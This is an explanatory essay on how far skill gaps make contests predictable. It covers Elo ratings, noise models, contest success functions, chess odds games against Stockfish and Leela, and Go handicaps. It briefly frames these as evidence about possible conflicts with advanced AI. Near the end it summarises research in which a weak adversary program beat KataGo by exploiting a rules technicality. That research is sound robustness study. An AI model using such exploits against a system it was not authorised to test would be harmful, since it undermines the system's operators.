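# When skill gaps make contest outcomes predictable and when chance dominates

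## How to measure whether the better side wins

The better side wins some contests almost every time and others only on average. A strong club chess player will beat a casual player in nearly every game, so a single game usually shows who is better. A single hand of poker shows very little, because the casual player can be dealt two aces and beat a professional who made no mistake. The professional's advantage emerges only over a large number of hands. The same question applies to battles, wars and possible conflicts involving artificial intelligence (AI). If one side makes somewhat better decisions than the other, will it almost certainly win, or does it only have better odds?

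The skill gap is how much better one side's decisions are than the other's, apart from any difference in resources. A commander with twice the troops and the same judgement has an advantage but no skill gap. The win-probability curve plots the chance that the stronger side wins one contest against the size of its advantage. Every curve starts at 50%, where the sides are equal, and rises as the advantage grows. It rises so steeply in chess-like contests that a moderate skill gap decides nearly every one, but slowly in poker-like contests, where the better side wins on average but often loses a single contest.

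Six features of a contest strongly affect the shape of its curve. One is randomness, meaning events that no player controls, such as dealt cards or dice rolls. *Skill vs. Chance Quantification and Relative Ranking* (Banerjee, Maitra and colleagues, 2024) separates games where randomness enters only at the start, as with the shuffle in rummy, from games such as Ludo, where a die limits the player's choices at every turn. Another feature is hidden information, meaning facts about the state of the contest that only one side knows. It often favours a mixed strategy, which means choosing moves at random with fixed probabilities so that an opponent cannot predict them. Luck can therefore enter without dice, as in rock-paper-scissors, where novices commonly beat experienced players (Gilbert and Wells, *Ludometrics*, 2018).

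The number of decisions matters because luck tends to average out over many of them, an effect called aggregation. Irreversibility is the degree to which one bad result ends the contest or cannot be undone. It can make a single stroke of luck final, but it can also let a side that has pulled ahead through skill stay ahead. The number of sides matters because weak sides can combine against a strong one. Finally, the sides may start with unequal resources, sometimes on purpose, as when the stronger player accepts a disadvantage called a handicap, or odds.

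### Elo ratings

Chess has the best-known version of the curve. An Elo rating, named after its inventor Arpad Elo, is a number fitted to past results so that the difference between two ratings predicts the expected score. The expected score is the average result per game, counting a win as 1, a draw as one half and a loss as 0. For a player who leads by D rating points,

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

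| Rating lead (D) | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.64 |
| 200 | 0.76 |
| 400 | 0.91 |
| 800 | 0.99 |

The 400 in the formula is an arbitrary choice of scale, which makes every 400 points multiply the odds by ten. An expected score differs from the chance of winning because it counts a draw as half a win. A score of 0.64 over a hundred games could come from 64 wins and 36 losses, or from 42 wins, 44 draws and 14 losses. The second pattern is more typical of strong players, and 44% of the games in the chess data that Gilbert and Wells used were draws.

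Ratings are calculated from game results, not from a direct measurement of skill. After each game, a player's rating changes by k × (S − E), where S is the actual score, E is the expected score, and k sets how fast ratings react. With k at 20, a player whose expected score was 0.64 gains 7.2 points for a win and loses 12.8 for a loss. If the predictions are right on average, these gains and losses cancel out. In *Measuring Skill and Chance in Games*, Duersch, Lambrecht and Oechssler (2017) tuned k separately for each game, choosing the value that made the predictions most accurate.

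In a game of pure chance, past results don't predict future ones, and every rating fluctuates around its starting value. Ratings can spread widely only if the same people keep winning. A wide spread is therefore evidence that skill matters, and it can be seen without knowing how the game works.

### Noise, and why the weaker side wants more of it

The Elo formula describes the curve without explaining why the better player ever loses. One simple explanation is that each side's performance varies from one contest to the next, and whoever performs better on the day wins. Suppose the difference between the two performances follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean d, the stronger side's average advantage, and standard deviation s, the typical size of the noise. Then

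chance that the stronger side wins = Φ(d/s)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, in *Contest Functions*, set out how the choice of noise determines the curve: normal noise gives this one, while another standard distribution, the extreme value distribution, gives the logistic curve that Elo's formula uses. Chess itself has not settled on one. In 2017 the United States federation used the logistic curve and the international federation still assumed normal distributions.

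Suppose the skill gap d is 1, and let s be the standard deviation of chance's effect on the margin. If s is 0.5, the stronger side wins with probability Φ(2), about 98%. If s is 2, it wins with probability Φ(0.5), about 69%. The increase in s raises the weaker side's chance of winning from about 2% to about 31%, with no change in either side's skill.

Only the ratio d/s enters the formula, so doubling the noise helps the weaker side exactly as much as halving the skill gap, and it may be easier to do. A gamble can help the weaker side even if it is bad on average. Suppose it widens d from 1 to 1.5 but also raises s from 0.5 to 2. The stronger side's chance falls to Φ(0.75), about 77%, and the underdog now wins 23% of the time instead of 2%. A favourite has the opposite interest and should give up some average advantage to reduce the noise. Raising s moves the odds towards 50% but never past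 it.

Game designers use chance deliberately. In *Volatility in Game Design*, Ernest (2012) recommends high volatility to widen the range of people who can enjoy playing each other, because anyone can win in the short term while more skilled players still win more in the long term.

As well as dice and cards, s covers fatigue, a clever move that a player happens to notice, and a guess about the opponent's plans. Gilbert and Wells argue for counting all of these as luck, because a player's skill changes slowly while performance varies from game to game. They seem right when the aim is to predict a single contest, because an upset counts the same whatever caused it. The source matters more when asking who can change s, since a tired player can sleep but nobody can take the dice out of backgammon.

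### Advantages in resources

When the advantage lies in troops, money or effort, economists use a contest success function. The commonest form goes back to Gordon Tullock's work on lobbying. If one side commits resources x and the other y, the first wins with probability

x^m / (x^m + y^m)

The exponent m determines how much a given advantage counts. With a two-to-one advantage, the larger side wins 67% of the time if m is 1, 80% if m is 2 and 97% if m is 5. Its chance of winning approaches 50% as m approaches zero and 100% as m grows without limit. *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* (Hirshleifer, 1989) applied the formula beyond lobbying to military combat, election campaigns and lawsuits, and *The Macrotechnology of Conflict* (Hirshleifer, 2000) named the exponent the decisiveness parameter. *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025) calls contests with m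 above 1 "rich-rewarding" and those with m below 1 "poor-rewarding".

Jia and colleagues show that when each side's chance of winning is proportional to its resources raised to a power m, the win probability follows the Elo curve once resources are put on a logarithmic scale. They interpret m as an inverse measure of noise, so a low m means a noisy contest. Doubling one side's resources is worth about 120 × m Elo points, which is about 120 points if m is 1 and 600 if m is 5. The same two-to-one advantage can therefore be a mild edge or a mismatch, depending on m.

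Tullock's formula also assumes that only the ratio counts, so that 200 against 100 is the same contest as 2,000 against 1,000. Hirshleifer proposed an alternative in which the difference counts:

1 / (1 + e^(k(y − x)))

where k now plays the part of m. The two can disagree badly. With k at 0.04, a side with 200 units beats a side with 100 about 98% of the time, and a side with 1,100 beats a side with 1,000 just as often. The ratio formula with m at 2 gives 80% for the first pairing and only 55% for the second. Hirshleifer expected the ratio form to suit something like an idealised battle, on a uniform field with full information and weapons that never flag. The difference form would fit better where the losing side has refuges, information is poor and the victor gets tired or distracted. Under those conditions a side that commits nothing at all still keeps some share of the prize, whereas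 under the ratio form it loses everything to an opponent who commits any amount, however small.

### Many rounds

A small edge in each round becomes a large edge in the match if there are enough rounds. A side that wins each round with probability 55% wins a best-of-three match 57% of the time, a best-of-seven 61%, a best-of-101 about 84%, and a best-of-1,001 about 99.9%. In the noise model, the expected lead over n rounds grows in proportion to n, but the random scatter grows only with the square root of n. The ratio d/s therefore also grows with the square root of n, so doubling it takes four times as many rounds.

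All of this assumes that the rounds are independent, and in many contests they are not. Suppose the better side wins 65% of rounds in half of all matches but only 45% in the other half, because of something fixed at the outset, such as a flawed plan or bad intelligence about the enemy. It still wins 55% of rounds on average, but it now wins a best-of-101 match only about 58% of the time and a best-of-1,001 match 50% of the time. Extra rounds average out the luck within each round, but here they make the effect of luck shared by all the rounds more certain.

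*How often does the best team win?* (Lopez, Matthews and Baumer, 2017) used about a decade of betting odds to estimate team strengths in the four big North American professional sports leagues, then calculated how likely the better of two randomly drawn teams was to win a single game on neutral ground. The median probability was 67% in basketball, 64% in American football, 57% in ice hockey and 56% in baseball. If those chances stayed the same throughout a best-of-seven series, the better team would win the series about 83% of the time in basketball and about 63% of the time in baseball.

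The strongest team in a league is more likely to finish with the best record when the season is longer. *Randomness in Competitions* (2012) calculates how often this team comes first in different sports. In its calculation, basketball and American football have the same rate of upsets, 37% of games, but basketball teams play about 80 games and football teams 16. The strongest team comes first 45% of the time in basketball and 30% in football. In baseball, where teams play 162 games and 44% are upsets, it comes first 31% of the time, so playing ten times as many games as in football roughly offsets the higher rate of upsets. These percentages are low partly because the strongest team has to finish ahead of about thirty rivals, any of which might have a lucky year.

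### Comparing games by their ratings

If a wide spread of ratings is evidence of skill, the spread can be used to compare games. According to Heidelberg University's *Skat and Poker* (2020), three of its economists, Duersch, Lambrecht and Oechssler, used an Elo-type system to rate all the players in more than four million online games of chess, poker and the German card game skat. The standard deviation of the ratings was over 170 points for chess and at most 30 for poker and skat.

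For comparison, Duersch and colleagues created an artificial game that was half luck by replacing every other result in the chess data with a coin toss. Its spread was 45, still wider than that of poker or skat. According to their abstract, three out of four chess games would have to be replaced with coin tosses before chess resembled poker. These findings fit poorly with the position of German courts, which treat poker as a game of chance and skat as a game of skill.

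Elo's formula converts these spreads into expected scores. A player who is one standard deviation better than the opponent has an expected score of about 0.73 in chess, 0.56 in the half-random version and at most 0.54 in poker or skat. Even so, the better of two such poker players has a 75% chance of being ahead after about a hundred games, according to Heidelberg University. A "game" in the 2017 version of the study was a two-player tournament that ran until one player held all the chips. This already averages over many hands, so a single hand would look even more random.

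Randomising half the results cut the spread of ratings to roughly a quarter of its original size, so the spread can't be read as a percentage of skill. It also depends on who plays. Duersch and colleagues note that if every chess player in the data had exactly the same skill, their method would classify chess as a game of pure chance. In their 2017 figures, which differ from the published ones, the spread among all players was 123 points for chess and 6 for poker. Among people with at least 100 recorded matches, it was 188 for chess and 31 for poker. Part of that increase is mechanical, since everyone starts at the same rating and someone who plays three games cannot get far from it.

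How often the better side wins also depends on who is matched with whom. Jerdee and Newman (2023), in *Luck, skill, and depth of competition in games and social hierarchies*, measured what they call depth, the number of steps between a typical pair of competitors, where a step is a gap large enough for the better one to win 73% of the time. Online chess had a depth of 1.17 steps and men's international football 1.73. This is probably because online chess players mostly meet opponents of about their own strength, while international football sometimes pairs a large country with a tiny one, rather than because football involves less luck. Jerdee and Newman suspect that people generally prefer even matches in sports and games because lopsided ones are dull. A war has no organiser to arrange an even match, so figures from tournaments and leagues may understate how one-sided real conflicts can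 be.

### Luck and skill as separate axes

The Heidelberg method places games on a single line from skill to luck. Richard Garfield, who designed the card game *Magic: The Gathering*, had objected to that line much earlier, in *You Really Can't Win Them All* (1997), an essay for the magazine *Duelist*. His counterexample is rando-chess, which is ordinary chess except that each player rolls two dice after their turn and wins immediately with a 12. All chess knowledge still helps in rando-chess, so the game contains as much skill as before, but it rewards that skill much less. A game of forty moves a side would have eighty rolls, and only about one such game in ten would pass without a 12.

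Garfield also describes the reverse case, a game in which both players hold out some fingers and the higher number wins. It has no luck and next to no skill, but anyone who understands the rule never loses to someone who doesn't. Duersch and colleagues give a similar example, a "game" that the older player always wins. Its players' ratings would spread without limit, so it would score higher than chess on their measure. A rating spread therefore measures how predictable the results are, and learned ability is only one possible cause of that predictability.

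Freethought Blogs' *Chess involves luck, and other propositions* recounts a later talk in which Garfield drew luck and skill as two perpendicular axes. Bingo is high in luck and low in skill, Go is the reverse, and tic-tac-toe is low in both. Poker is high in both, which is why people can spend years getting better at it and still lose to a beginner on a given night.

The win-probability curve shows only how much skill raises the chance of winning, and it can be flat for two reasons. It may rise slowly, so that each extra bit of skill adds little but a player with a large enough advantage still wins nearly always. It may also have a ceiling below 100%, as in a simpler version of rando-chess from the same blog post. The players finish their game and then roll one die, and on a 1 the loser becomes the winner. A player with a 64% chance at chess has a 59% chance at this game. A player who never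 loses at chess wins 83% of the time, which is the highest rate possible.

Jerdee and Newman built both possibilities into one formula and fitted it to six sports and games, including chess, Scrabble, tennis and football. They found little evidence of a ceiling in any of them but could not rule one out. When most matches are close, a low ceiling and a gentle slope produce similar results, so researchers need contests between very unequal opponents to tell the two apart.

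## Chess: full information and material handicaps

Both chess players see the whole board, and no dice or cards affect the game. The only thing decided at random is who plays White. *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations* (2025), a paper on the website of FIDE, the international chess federation, puts White's average score at about 54 to 56%, an advantage worth roughly 30 to 40 rating points. The remaining unpredictability comes from the players, as when one faces an opening that the other studied the week before.

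A game also has enough moves for a small difference in accuracy to add up. Suppose one player has a 2% chance of a serious blunder on each move and the other has a 0.5% chance. Over forty moves, the first player will blunder at least once in 55% of games and the second in 18%. A player who loses a piece usually can't win it back, and the opponent can then exchange pieces until the extra one decides the game.

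Strong players punish a single mistake at once. In game six of the 2026 world championship match against Gukesh D, Javokhir Sindarov gave up a rook for a less valuable piece on move 13 and got a sharp position in return. According to *WCC 2026 Round 6* (2026), a report by the free chess server Lichess, pressure on Gukesh's king and clock led to a blunder on move 23. Sindarov won two moves later.

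Huge upsets do happen. *The 1858-Rated Kid Who Beat a Super-GM* (ChessBase, July 2026) presents a game in which a young Thai player, Pakornnarong Liukasemsarn, beat the grandmaster Andrey Esipenko, who missed several strong attacking chances. "Super-GM" usually means a player whose rating has passed 2700. A player who trails by 840 points has an expected score below 0.01 and so should win fewer than one in a hundred games.

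### Draws between strong players

At the top level, the better player often fails to win because a small advantage may not be enough to force checkmate against a careful defender. Lichess' *WCC 2026 Round 3* (2026) describes how Gukesh and Sindarov drew again in the third game of their match, even though Sindarov was short of time.

Lichess' *Predicting the Outcome of Chess Games* measured how often players draw in classical (slow) chess, using ten years of results between players rated 2500 or more. Players rated 2600 drew about 60% of their games against each other, and players rated 2750 drew about 67%. Casual players hardly ever draw. *How likely are you to win a game of chess?* found draws in only 3.5% of two million online games.

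Lichess' method converts an expected score into a chance of winning by subtracting the points expected from draws. It first adds 35 points to White's rating and applies Elo's formula, which gives a 2600 player with White an expected score of 0.62 against a 2550 player. It then estimates the draw rate, here 52.8%. Each draw is worth half a point, so draws contribute 0.264 of the 0.62. Wins contribute the other 0.356, so White wins 35.6% of the time and loses 11.6%.

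A 200-point lead gives an expected score of 0.76. If a 2750 player meets a 2550 player equally often with each colour, the same method gives the stronger player about 55% wins, 42% draws and 3% losses. Two casual players with the same gap, drawing 3.5% of their games, would produce about 74% wins and 22% losses for the stronger one. The expected score is the same, but draws replace nearly all the upsets among the experts. A strong player who must win is therefore much less likely to get the needed result than one who only has to avoid losing.

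*Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* points out that Elo's own model allows only wins and losses, and that it assumes every player's performance varies by the same amount, although stronger players may well be more consistent. The model still predicts average scores reasonably well.

### An amateur against Stockfish

In a chess handicap, the stronger player usually starts without a piece, so "queen odds" means playing without a queen. Such handicaps are a convenient way to measure how large a deficit in resources skill can overcome. By the usual count, a pawn is worth 1 point, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9, so a player without a handicap starts with 39 points.

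*When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, a 2023 post by the pseudonymous blogger titotal, reports a set of games against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. titotal estimated their own rating at about 1100 and Stockfish's at 3549. With equal material, Elo's formula gives titotal an expected score of about one in 1.3 million.

| Stockfish plays without | titotal's results |
|---|---|
| Queen | 9 wins in 10 games |
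| Two bishops | 2 wins in 4 games |
| Rook | About 20 losses before the first draw, then about 30 more games before the first win |
| Knight | No wins in a few games |

At queen odds against Stockfish, titotal, an amateur, avoided obvious blunders and exchanged pieces at every opportunity. titotal started with 39 points of material against Stockfish's 30, a 30% advantage. Once both sides have exchanged all their knights and bishops, the count is 27 to 18, a 50% advantage, and Stockfish has fewer pieces left to set traps with.

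Rook odds were much harder for titotal than two-bishop odds, although a rook is worth only one point less than two bishops by the usual count. A rook starts in the corner and is most useful late in the game, so titotal was in effect playing the opening against Stockfish with equal forces. By the time the extra rook could join in, Stockfish had usually won back most of the material.

The samples are small, and four games at two-bishop odds are too few to estimate the true rate well. But the program lost nine out of ten games at queen odds, which shows that a big enough material deficit can defeat a program that no human can beat on equal terms. A later section discusses the lesson titotal drew from this about conflict with advanced AI.

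### Bots trained to play with a handicap

Stockfish was a weak test of how large a handicap skill can overcome, because its developers built it for normal chess. Other engines had the same problem. In 2020 the grandmaster David Smerdon beat the engine Komodo 5–1 at knight odds (Doggers, *Man vs. Machine*). According to *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025), even the top engines before 2023 could not consistently beat players rated above 2000 in odds games.

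That changed when volunteers adapted Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that learned chess by playing against itself. Their first versions were beatable. Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* put the bot that plays without a queen at around 1800 on Lichess's scale in rapid games. Sadler, a grandmaster, records that fellow grandmaster David Navara won a ten-game odds match 7–3 in March 2024. The volunteers then trained separate neural networks for particular handicaps and changed how the engine searches.

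Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* provides the best evidence at slow time limits. On 29 November 2025, 19 strong players at a Jerusalem chess club played Leela online for prize money. Each had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move. In the 31 games at rook odds, against players with an average rating of 2166, Leela won 18, drew 8 and lost 5. A player rated about 2320 would be expected to get the same score with a full set of pieces. The field was young, and young players are often better than their ratings, so 2320 may be too low.

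In blitz, where each player has only a few minutes for the whole game, the bots are competitive with the best players in the world. Two forum threads, *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025) and *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (Guier, 2025), give the scores of three matches. The scores come from Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the bots on his home computers.

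| Leela plays without | Opponent | Time limit | Leela's wins, draws, losses | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Joel Benjamin, grandmaster | Classical | 1, 5, 2 | 44% |
| Knight | Fabiano Caruana, then world number 2 | Blitz | 8, 1, 0 | 94% |
| Knight | Hikaru Nakamura, a leading blitz player | Blitz | 13, 2, 1 | 88% |
| Rook | Jerusalem field, average 2166 | Classical | 18, 8, 5 | 71% |
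| Rook | Top-50 grandmasters, average 2714 | Blitz | 39, 11, 9 | 75% |

A public challenge in March 2026 used a larger handicap: Leela played without its queen, and the human gave up only a knight in return. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) offered $300 to the first titled player with a Lichess blitz rating above 2500 who could win more games than they lost over 30 consecutive games. Several grandmasters and many international masters (the title below grandmaster) tried. Only Jeffery Xiong, rated over 2700 in FIDE's blitz list, succeeded, with 20 points to Leela's 14. The runner-up scored 25 to 32, and nobody else got much above 30%. A further challenge, at odds of two knights, opened on 21 March.

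### How the bots exploit human error

Stockfish looks for the move that does best against the best reply. That works well from an equal position, but a side that is a queen down loses to best play whatever it does. Stockfish's search then does little to favor positions that are difficult for the opponent over simple ones.

Suppose an engine that is far behind must choose between two moves. The first gives it an expected score of 0.10 whatever the reply. The second sets a trap that gives it 0 if its human opponent finds the correct reply and 0.60 otherwise. An engine that assumes the best reply will choose the first move. But if the human finds the correct reply only half the time, the trap has an expected score of 0.30, three times as high.

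Kaufman applied the same reasoning to a real position when answering a question from Brunetti (2024) in *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match*. One move gave up a rook, and another allowed a checkmate that began with a sacrifice. Both moves lost against perfect play, but Kaufman preferred the second because even a grandmaster might miss the mate.

During training, the Leela bots learn where people go wrong. In Kaufman's forum discussion *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, contributor Kolby Mcgowan explains that a network plays a piece down against another network that imitates human play. The two never switch colours, so the first learns how to play from behind and what kind of replies to expect. Each network trains on between 100,000 and 500,000 games.

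A further change, Joshi's search-contempt, altered the search itself. Leela explores a tree of possible moves and replies, and its neural network evaluates the positions, called nodes, that it reaches. The standard search concentrates more and more on replies that turn out well for the opponent, so after thousands of nodes it evaluates positions almost as if the opponent will reply perfectly. Search-contempt examines an opponent's position up to a set limit, then freezes the proportions in which it has been trying the replies. From then on it samples replies in those proportions, even if deeper search shows that some of them are blunders. The search keeps improving the engine's own moves while still allowing for mistakes by the opponent.

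Joshi tested the two methods at queen odds against a fixed opponent:

| Nodes searched per move | Wins with standard search | Wins with search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With the standard method, letting the engine think more eventually made its results worse, because the extra thinking improved its play against a perfect opponent rather than the imperfect one it faced. After the project adopted search-contempt, the odds bots gained about 150 rating points against people online, so the benefit extended beyond the test opponent.

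The bots also avoid exchanges, the opposite of titotal's strategy. *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025) says that it is better to be behind by 9 to 8 than by 5 to 4. Keeping pieces on the board stops the material ratio from getting worse and leaves more ways for the human to go wrong. An underdog normally wants more noise. In the terms of the noise model, complicated positions increase the spread, but they also increase the skill gap in Leela's favor, because the human makes most of the extra mistakes.

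Players had little room for error in the Jerusalem games. Nobody who won at rook odds scored below 97% for accuracy on Lichess, which compares a player's moves with Stockfish's choices, and some players scored 90 to 92% and lost. According to the Leela Chess Zero project, missing the decisive tactics was rarely an obvious blunder. Master-level players can usually spot such tactics with enough time, but Leela kept the positions so complicated that they eventually overlooked something.

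### The effect of thinking time

Leela usually moves within a second or two, so the time limit mainly affects the human. This is why Benjamin, though rated much lower than Caruana or Nakamura, did better at the same handicap. Benjamin, who had worked for IBM on Deep Blue's 1997 match against Garry Kasparov, won two games and lost one at classical time limits, while Caruana managed one draw in nine blitz games.

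Leela's rook-odds results correspond roughly to a rating of 2909 in blitz and 2321 in the classical games at Jerusalem, given the strength of its opponents. The difference of almost 600 points is somewhat more than the 500 or so that Leela Chess Zero gives as the standard estimate for ordinary chess.

A separate estimate is consistent with this. In the thread quoted by Guier, Kaufman estimated that tripling a player's time is worth roughly 200 points. Over 60 moves, the Jerusalem limit gave each player two hours, while the usual blitz limit of three minutes plus two seconds a move gives five minutes. Two hours is 24 times as long, which by Kaufman's rule should be worth about 580 points.

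Even one extra second a move helped Leela's opponents in the queen-for-knight challenge. Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games, most of them with three minutes a player and no added time. The organisers then added a second per move, and Leela's performance fell by more than 100 points. Beating Leela took more than 70 moves on average, so the change gave a winning player over a minute of extra time in a three-minute game. Some of the players' improvement may have come from practice, since most of them played the slower games after the faster ones.

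In *Queen for Knight challenge*, the chess programmer Whittington (2026) objected that blitz results prove nothing because players overlook things too easily at that speed. Kaufman replied that a bot's rating at long time limits would be several hundred points lower, but that a strong grandmaster playing blitz is not very different from a 2200 player with half an hour. Whittington is right that the blitz scores don't show how a grandmaster would do with time to think, but they do show the effect of thinking much faster than an opponent, which is an advantage in any contest with a clock.

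Kaufman estimates that in classical games, a player would need a rating of about 2400, typical of an international master, to break even with Leela at rook odds. At knight odds, the player would need about 2600, typical of a strong grandmaster. With 45 minutes instead of 90, the human would need about 100 points more. The knight estimate is much less certain than the rook estimate because it is based on little more than Benjamin's eight games and a single win by Leela against the top-rated player in Jerusalem.

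### What a piece is worth

It is tempting to turn a handicap into a fixed number of rating points, but the number depends on who is playing. titotal quotes Kaufman's estimates of what a knight is worth at different levels:

| Player giving knight odds | Opponent who would break even | Value of the knight in rating points |
|---|---|---|
| 2400 | 1800 | 600 |
| 1800 | 1400 | 400 |
| 1400 | 1100 | 300 |
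| 1100 | 900 | 200 |

An extra piece is more valuable to a player who can keep it and knows how to use it. Kaufman estimates that a knight handicap is worth around 1,000 rating points when the opponent is at international master level. It is worth perhaps 50 between average eight-year-olds, because either child may lose another piece in the next few moves.

The skill of the side without the piece matters too, especially its skill at playing from behind. titotal, rated about 1100, won nine games out of ten against Stockfish at queen odds. In Whittington's thread, Kaufman says players below FIDE master, a title that usually requires a rating of 2300, generally can't win a blitz match against Leela at the same odds. The time limit explains part of the difference. Much of the rest must come from Leela's specialised training, because Stockfish was already far stronger than any human at ordinary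 chess.

The usual point values are also a poor guide at the start of a game. Taking a particular pawn as 1, Kaufman values a missing knight at 3, a bishop at 3.5, a rook at about 4 and a queen at 8. These values fit titotal's experience, since two bishops count for 7 and a rook for only about 4. They also fit the experience of Nakamura, who lost 14–2 at knight odds and expected rook odds to make a bigger difference, but still lost the rook-odds match 9.5–4.5.

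No amount of skill can make up for every handicap. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* includes a comment from someone who had played perhaps 15 normal games of chess. With Leela missing both bishops and both knights, this player won after about nine attempts. The player exchanged pieces until Leela had so few possible moves that each one could be checked for danger.

That analysis also gives reasons to think the bots' online record overstates their strength. People who start winning tend to stop or choose a smaller advantage, while people who are losing keep trying. Many players copy Leela's fast pace even when they have time to think, and some resign early because a rematch is always available. Its author guesses that the ratings estimated from these games are a couple of hundred points too high. Jerusalem avoided some of these problems by offering prizes and longer games.

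The bots have also had far more practice at these contests than a side in a new conflict could expect. They had played more than a million games on Lichess by December 2025, on top of their training against imitations of human players. Their opponents need practice too. According to Kaufman, the grandmaster David Paravyan played well over a hundred blitz games at knight odds before winning one, and then won a few more. Handicap games therefore measure how large a material disadvantage an engine can overcome when it has complete information, fixed rules and extensive practice with that disadvantage, and a queen handicap can't be converted into a number of soldiers.

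## Go: many small decisions and unexpected weaknesses

Go, like chess, has no dice or hidden information, but a player wins by controlling more of the board, not by trapping one decisive piece. Players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a grid, usually 19 lines by 19, and the stones never move. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group. When the opponent fills the last empty point next to a group, the whole group comes off the board. A group that surrounds two separate empty points is safe, because the opponent can't fill both at once. The game ends when both players pass.

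Moving first is an advantage, so White, who moves second, receives extra points called komi. Players now think about 7.5 points is fair, according to a discussion in game designer Frank Lantz's newsletter. The half point rules out a tied score.

The full board has 361 points, and a game often lasts more than 200 moves, compared with 80 in a chess game of 40 moves a side. Most moves gain or lose only a little, but these small differences add up in the final score. Suppose the better player gains an average of a tenth of a point per turn, with a standard deviation of one point. If the turns are independent, that player has a 74% chance of being ahead after 40 turns and an 86% chance after 120.

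A small lead also matters more in Go than in chess, because a Go player who finishes half a point ahead wins, while a small lead between strong chess players often ends in a draw. Setbacks are often easier to survive in Go. Neither player runs out of stones, so someone who loses a group in one corner can still make up the points elsewhere.

### Counting levels of skill

Bill Robertie, a backgammon champion, measured the depth of a game by counting the levels of skill between a beginner and the game's champion. A player at any level beats players one level below about 75% of the time. Jerdee and Newman's depth instead measures the gap between a typical pair of competitors.

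*Depth, balancing, and limits of the Elo model* (Cauwet, Teytaud and colleagues, 2015) credits Robertie with a figure of 40 for Go. It combines his results with estimates from Elo ratings to get 16 for chess and 4 for backgammon. The figure for poker is 1 or 2.

The order is plausible, but the figures probably exaggerate the distance between Go and chess. Cauwet and colleagues define a step as a 60% win rate, which is about 70 Elo points, while a step defined as a 75% win rate is about 191. They give 14 levels for Go on a small 9-by-9 board, where computer players' ratings spanned about 2,200 points. That range contains about 31 steps at 60% or 11 at 75%, so 14 levels fits neither definition.

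Comparing the games at a single win rate is safer. Cauwet and colleagues describe a count by S. Ravera, who used European ratings to find 13 levels of Go player, each beating the level below 75% of the time. In chess, the range from 800 to 2800 contains about 11 levels at the same win rate. Ravera's method probably missed some levels because it used only whole ranks, but starting the chess count at 400 instead of 800 would also bring chess up to 13. Go may well be deeper than chess, but the evidence is much weaker than the figures of 40 and 16 suggest.

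The count therefore depends on the win rate and on which players it includes, and it is meaningless without some restriction on the players. Cauwet and colleagues imagine players who each spell out a number on the board with their stones and resign to anyone with a lower number. These players could form an enormous ladder of skill without any of them playing well.

Board size also matters. In NoGo, a variant of Go that forbids captures, the ratings of the same seven programs spanned 186 points on a 5-by-5 board and 263 on a 6-by-6 board.

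### Handicap stones

In a handicap game, the weaker player takes Black and places extra stones, usually two to nine, before White's first move. White's komi is typically half a point, just enough to prevent a tie. Among amateurs, the number of stones normally matches the difference in rank, which allows much finer adjustments than removing chess pieces.

A handicap stone, like a knight in chess, is worth more to players who know how to use it. According to Ravera's figures, near-beginners need a lead of four ranks to have a 75% chance of winning, while strong amateurs need only one. If one stone makes up for one rank, it is worth about 48 Elo points to near-beginners and 191 to strong amateurs.

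Handicap stones give Black a lead without reducing the number of decisions left, so a stronger White has a hundred or more turns to make up the deficit a point or two at a time. Black can't simplify the game by exchanging pieces, as a chess player would. The nearest equivalent is to settle large areas early and avoid fights, which leaves White less of the board to contest.

### Programs against professionals

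AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016 and China's Ke Jie 3–0 in 2017, without a handicap. Lee's one win came after three defeats (Fortune, 2016). AlphaGo Zero, which learned entirely by playing against itself, then won 100–0 against the version that had defeated Lee. A player rated 600 points above an opponent has an expected score of about 0.97 and would win 100 games in a row only about 5% of the time, so the gap between the two programs was probably larger than that.

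By 2026, a match between the best human and a top program needed a handicap. In July, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, took two stones in each of three games against KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. Two stones are worth about 17 points, according to the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). Shin also had five hours plus 30 seconds a move, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during Shin's turns. The aim was to give both sides roughly equal chances, according to Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026).

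Shin lost the first game badly. In the second, Shin chose an opening that settled much of the board early, came under heavy pressure in the middle of the game, and won by 4.5 points. The Korean journalist 권 (2026) reported in *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다* that Shin won the third game more comfortably, by 11.5 points. If the two stones were worth 17 points, KataGo made up about 12 points in the second game and 5 or 6 in the third.

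If the players were evenly matched, Shin would win 2–1 or 3–0 half the time, so the match can't show which side the handicap favoured. It does suggest that two stones and extra time nearly make up the difference in skill. Seventeen points is less than 5% of the board, yet without that help even the best human would have little hope against KataGo in normal play.

### How a weak program beat KataGo

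Despite these results, a program can beat KataGo on equal terms without being a stronger Go player. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program, which they call an adversary, that beat KataGo in almost every game but lost to human amateurs.

KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search explores continuations. The adversary used similar methods but trained against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving to stronger ones as its win rate rose. It learned only from its own moves, and its search used KataGo's network to predict the replies.

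The first adversary exploited a technicality in the computer rules. It won 99.9% of games by tricking KataGo, which was playing without search, into passing when the adversary was ahead under those rules. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing until the result was beyond doubt, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

They repeated the training against the protected version and got a second adversary with a much more serious attack. Its training took about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's own. It also beat KataGo without the protection:

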